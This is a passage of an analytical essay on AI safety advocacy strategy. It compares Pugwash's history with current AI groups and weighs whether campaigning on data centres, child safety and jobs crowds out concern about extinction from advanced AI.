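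McCoy expected Congress to pass some AI legislation in any case, and thought the organized groups that turned up would shape it. He called worries about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres the "symptoms" of one disease, a small set of investors and executives who answer to nobody. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, said extinction was his main concern but campaigners had to take "side roads" to reach that subject. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, complained that people already harmed by AI have little voice in the field. Samuel Okoye had made a similar complaint about poor countries at Pugwash's meeting in Rehovot.

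They were right that warnings about extinction alone have not mobilized many people. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. But the "symptoms" argument has the same weakness as Pugwash's claim that reducing poverty would prevent war. Congress could protect children from chatbots and compensate workers without slowing the development of more dangerous systems.

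Sherman's time at the Center for AI Safety gives some support to Leicht's worry about credibility. The center hired him to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips circulated in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the laboratories down. The problem was his language rather than a new subject, but an organization that wants to reach angry people will probably face this problem more often.

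### What groups did in 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, has tried both approaches. In October 2025 it published an open letter demanding only that superintelligence be prohibited until scientists broadly agreed it could be made safe and the public strongly supported it. The letter had over 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

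Five months later the institute announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a coalition of religious, conservative, labour and progressive groups had written. Its 33 principles include the same prohibition, and others concern children's emotional attachment to chatbots, labels on AI-made content, monopolies and privacy. More than 900 people and 313 organizations have signed. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute was also spending up to $8 million on advertising in five states. That March, Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the institute on a form for reporting harm from companion chatbots and on training for crisis counsellors.

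The declaration has kept the prohibition, so the other causes have not taken over its text. But the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American trade union federation, endorsed only the declaration's "spirit" and attached a statement with eight policies of its own. These include collective bargaining and copyright protection, and none mentions superintelligence.

In a poll for the declaration, 73 per cent of 1,004 likely voters wanted children protected from manipulative AI, and 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone had proved it safe. If the prohibition is nearly as popular as child protection, campaigners may not need to add other issues to win support for it. But people can tell a pollster they favour a prohibition without caring enough to vote for it.

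Some groups have found more allies without taking on new issues. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). Its signers included Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies as well as AI safety groups. They asked for binding federal standards on the most advanced AI, compulsory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. They mentioned child safety rules for chatbots only as a further measure worth attention. In November, Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, joined a lawsuit to stop five companies from developing the most advanced systems. Its partners described the danger as bioweapons and cyberattacks in Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026).

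Other organizations have moved towards the safety groups' original subject. In December 2025 more than 230 organizations asked Congress to halt new data centres because of their demand for water and energy, according to Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025). Food & Water Watch (2026), the environmental group behind the letter, added lost jobs and social instability to its case in a report the next March. By November Schlosberg and Jones (2026), in *It’s Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*, wrote on the group's website that the advance of AI threatened the economy, democracy and the planet. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for campaigning against AI in surveillance and warfare, published *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). The group's director, Evan Greer, wanted strict regulation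 to prevent future harm and companies held accountable for the harm they had already done.

On 14 February 2025 the British government changed the agenda of its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It kept its work on chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. It also gained a team to study criminal uses of AI, such as making images of child sexual abuse, which added other social harms to its agenda under the heading of security.

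The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said at the time that the institute's work would not change. A government statement to Parliament ten days later (Parallel Parliament, 2025) still included dangers from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, critics objected to the loss of work on bias. The institute does not depend on members or donors, so the change is better evidence of ministers' priorities than of what helps an organization survive.

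### Does one worry crowd out another?

Leicht feared that other causes would push out concern about extinction, but critics of the safety groups have long feared the reverse. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in which the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with their opening text, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news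 items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter. Reading headlines about threats to humanity raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

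| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

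A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The p-values are adjusted because researchers who test many hypotheses (69 in this case) will find some differences by luck. Only the increase in the first row has a p-value clearly below the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall in perceived impact in the second experiment just misses the threshold. It would have been some evidence of distraction if it had appeared again in the third, larger experiment, but it did not. People in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

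This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines about extinction do not make people forget about present harms. It is less useful to a safety group that wants to know whether campaigning on child safety would weaken concern about extinction, because the published experiments did not test the effect in that direction. In the main measures, participants also rated each danger separately and could give them all high scores, whereas an organization has to divide its staff among them. The experiments did not measure budgets, staff time or what legislators do, and they tested people's reactions to a single reading, in 2024.

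*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, goes further and recommends assuming that claims of distraction are generally false. That may be reasonable for public opinion, but Pugwash is a counterexample for organizations, because more of its small meetings in the 1970s were about development and energy than about nuclear weapons.

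Politicians may also be willing to do only so much about AI. The writer Andy Masley, who worries about advanced AI himself, suggests that a politician who supports a ban on data centres may get enough credit for being tough on AI to ignore the regulation of models. Voters might then see a second AI bill as unnecessary. Masley calls his views on this speculative and gives no example of it happening. In the September letter, by contrast, groups with very different interests asked senators for the same rules on advanced AI.

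### How far the comparison with Pugwash holds

Money is the most obvious difference. In 1967 Pugwash's central office ran on roughly $100,000 to $150,000 a year in today's money. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour ask for several hundred times as much to give ControlAI a concrete chance of winning a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) within a few years. The Future of Life Institute has more than 35 full-time staff.

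A group with that kind of money can hire a labour economist or a child psychologist, whereas Pugwash relied on volunteers. A rich AI group can therefore more easily add a subject without taking time from its first one. But its employees have jobs to protect, which Calogero said was not true of Pugwash's officials. If the group's original cause lost support, its employees would have more reason than he did to find another.

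Pugwash's funding record is also a poor guide for groups that raise money from the public, which Pugwash hardly tried to do. The record is more relevant to AI groups that work as Pugwash did, by arranging private talks between rival companies or governments. Such groups depend on trust, which a noisy campaign about data centres could weaken. Anyone can join a campaigning group's protests and try to change its message, whereas Pugwash's committee chose who came to its meetings.

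The subjects are also more closely connected in AI. Nuclear missiles and rural poverty had different causes, and different ministries dealt with them. In AI, the same few companies build the systems that worry parents, trade unions and people who fear extinction, and one law on independent testing or legal liability could help all three groups. This makes alliances more promising for AI groups than they were for Pugwash, at least on rules that apply to the companies as a whole.

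Pugwash turned to development and energy mostly when nuclear war was drawing less attention. AI safety groups are not in that position at the end of 2026. Greer's group wrote in September that fear of AI was "going mainstream", after heads of leading companies had called for a pause. Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that Guardrails Action and progressive groups had sent candidates for Congress a letter threatening "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules. The more relevant precedent is Calogero's advice in 1990 to keep working on disarmament while governments were ready to act.

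A lull could still come, and the right response would depend on its cause. If AI progress slowed for good, the danger might be smaller, and moving people to other subjects would make sense. If people got used to powerful AI, the danger could keep growing unnoticed, as the Soviet nuclear arsenal did after the test ban. In that case a group would do better to keep some specialists working on it, as Pugwash did with chemical weapons while the official talks achieved little.

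### Biological weapons and cooling water

Pugwash had the most influence where its members understood the subject, officials were working on it, a partner had money, and the work lasted for years. A safety group could check whether any subject it is considering adding meets these conditions.

Biological weapons made with the help of AI meet most of them. Safety researchers know how to test what a model will tell its users and whether its safeguards work. Officials are already interested, since the AI Security Institute studies this danger. The institute also works with the British defence ministry's science laboratory, which could be a well-funded partner. The work also serves the original aim, because an engineered epidemic is one of the catastrophes these groups were founded to prevent.

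However, someone who understands AI models may not know which steps in making a biological weapon are difficult, so they could easily overestimate or underestimate how much a model helps. Physicists at Pugwash made a comparable mistake about germ weapons in 1962. An AI group would need microbiologists from the start and would have to keep them for years.

Data centres' use of water for cooling is a much worse fit, because AI researchers usually have no special knowledge of water supplies. Officials are already acting on data centres. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, local governments have often paused construction, and New York recently became the first state to do so. There are also many possible partners. More than 520 organizations had joined the call for a national halt by June, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47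 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), but a coalition that large does not need a few AI researchers.

Safety groups could also damage their reputation for accuracy. Masley argues that many popular claims about data centres and water are misleading. For example, a widely read headline described a data centre "guzzling" water, but the story was about its construction, not its normal operation. Safety groups already ask people to believe something that sounds like science fiction, so he thinks they can't risk repeating weak statistics about simpler matters.

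Local campaigns would also do little to prevent a catastrophe. Schneier (2026) finds in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* that they work best against early proposals that might never have been built. In Saline township, Michigan, officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI, but the developers sued and construction went ahead. Masley cites an estimate that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by five to ten hours, even if companies built none of the blocked centres elsewhere. He adds that most such bans affect the computers that serve customers, not the few large sites where companies train their most advanced models.

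A national halt would be different because it could limit the computing power available for training. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill from Senator Sanders's office, quotes earlier calls to pause AI development and prohibit superintelligence among its reasons. A safety group could support such a bill as a limit on dangerous technology and leave the argument about water to people with expertise in it.
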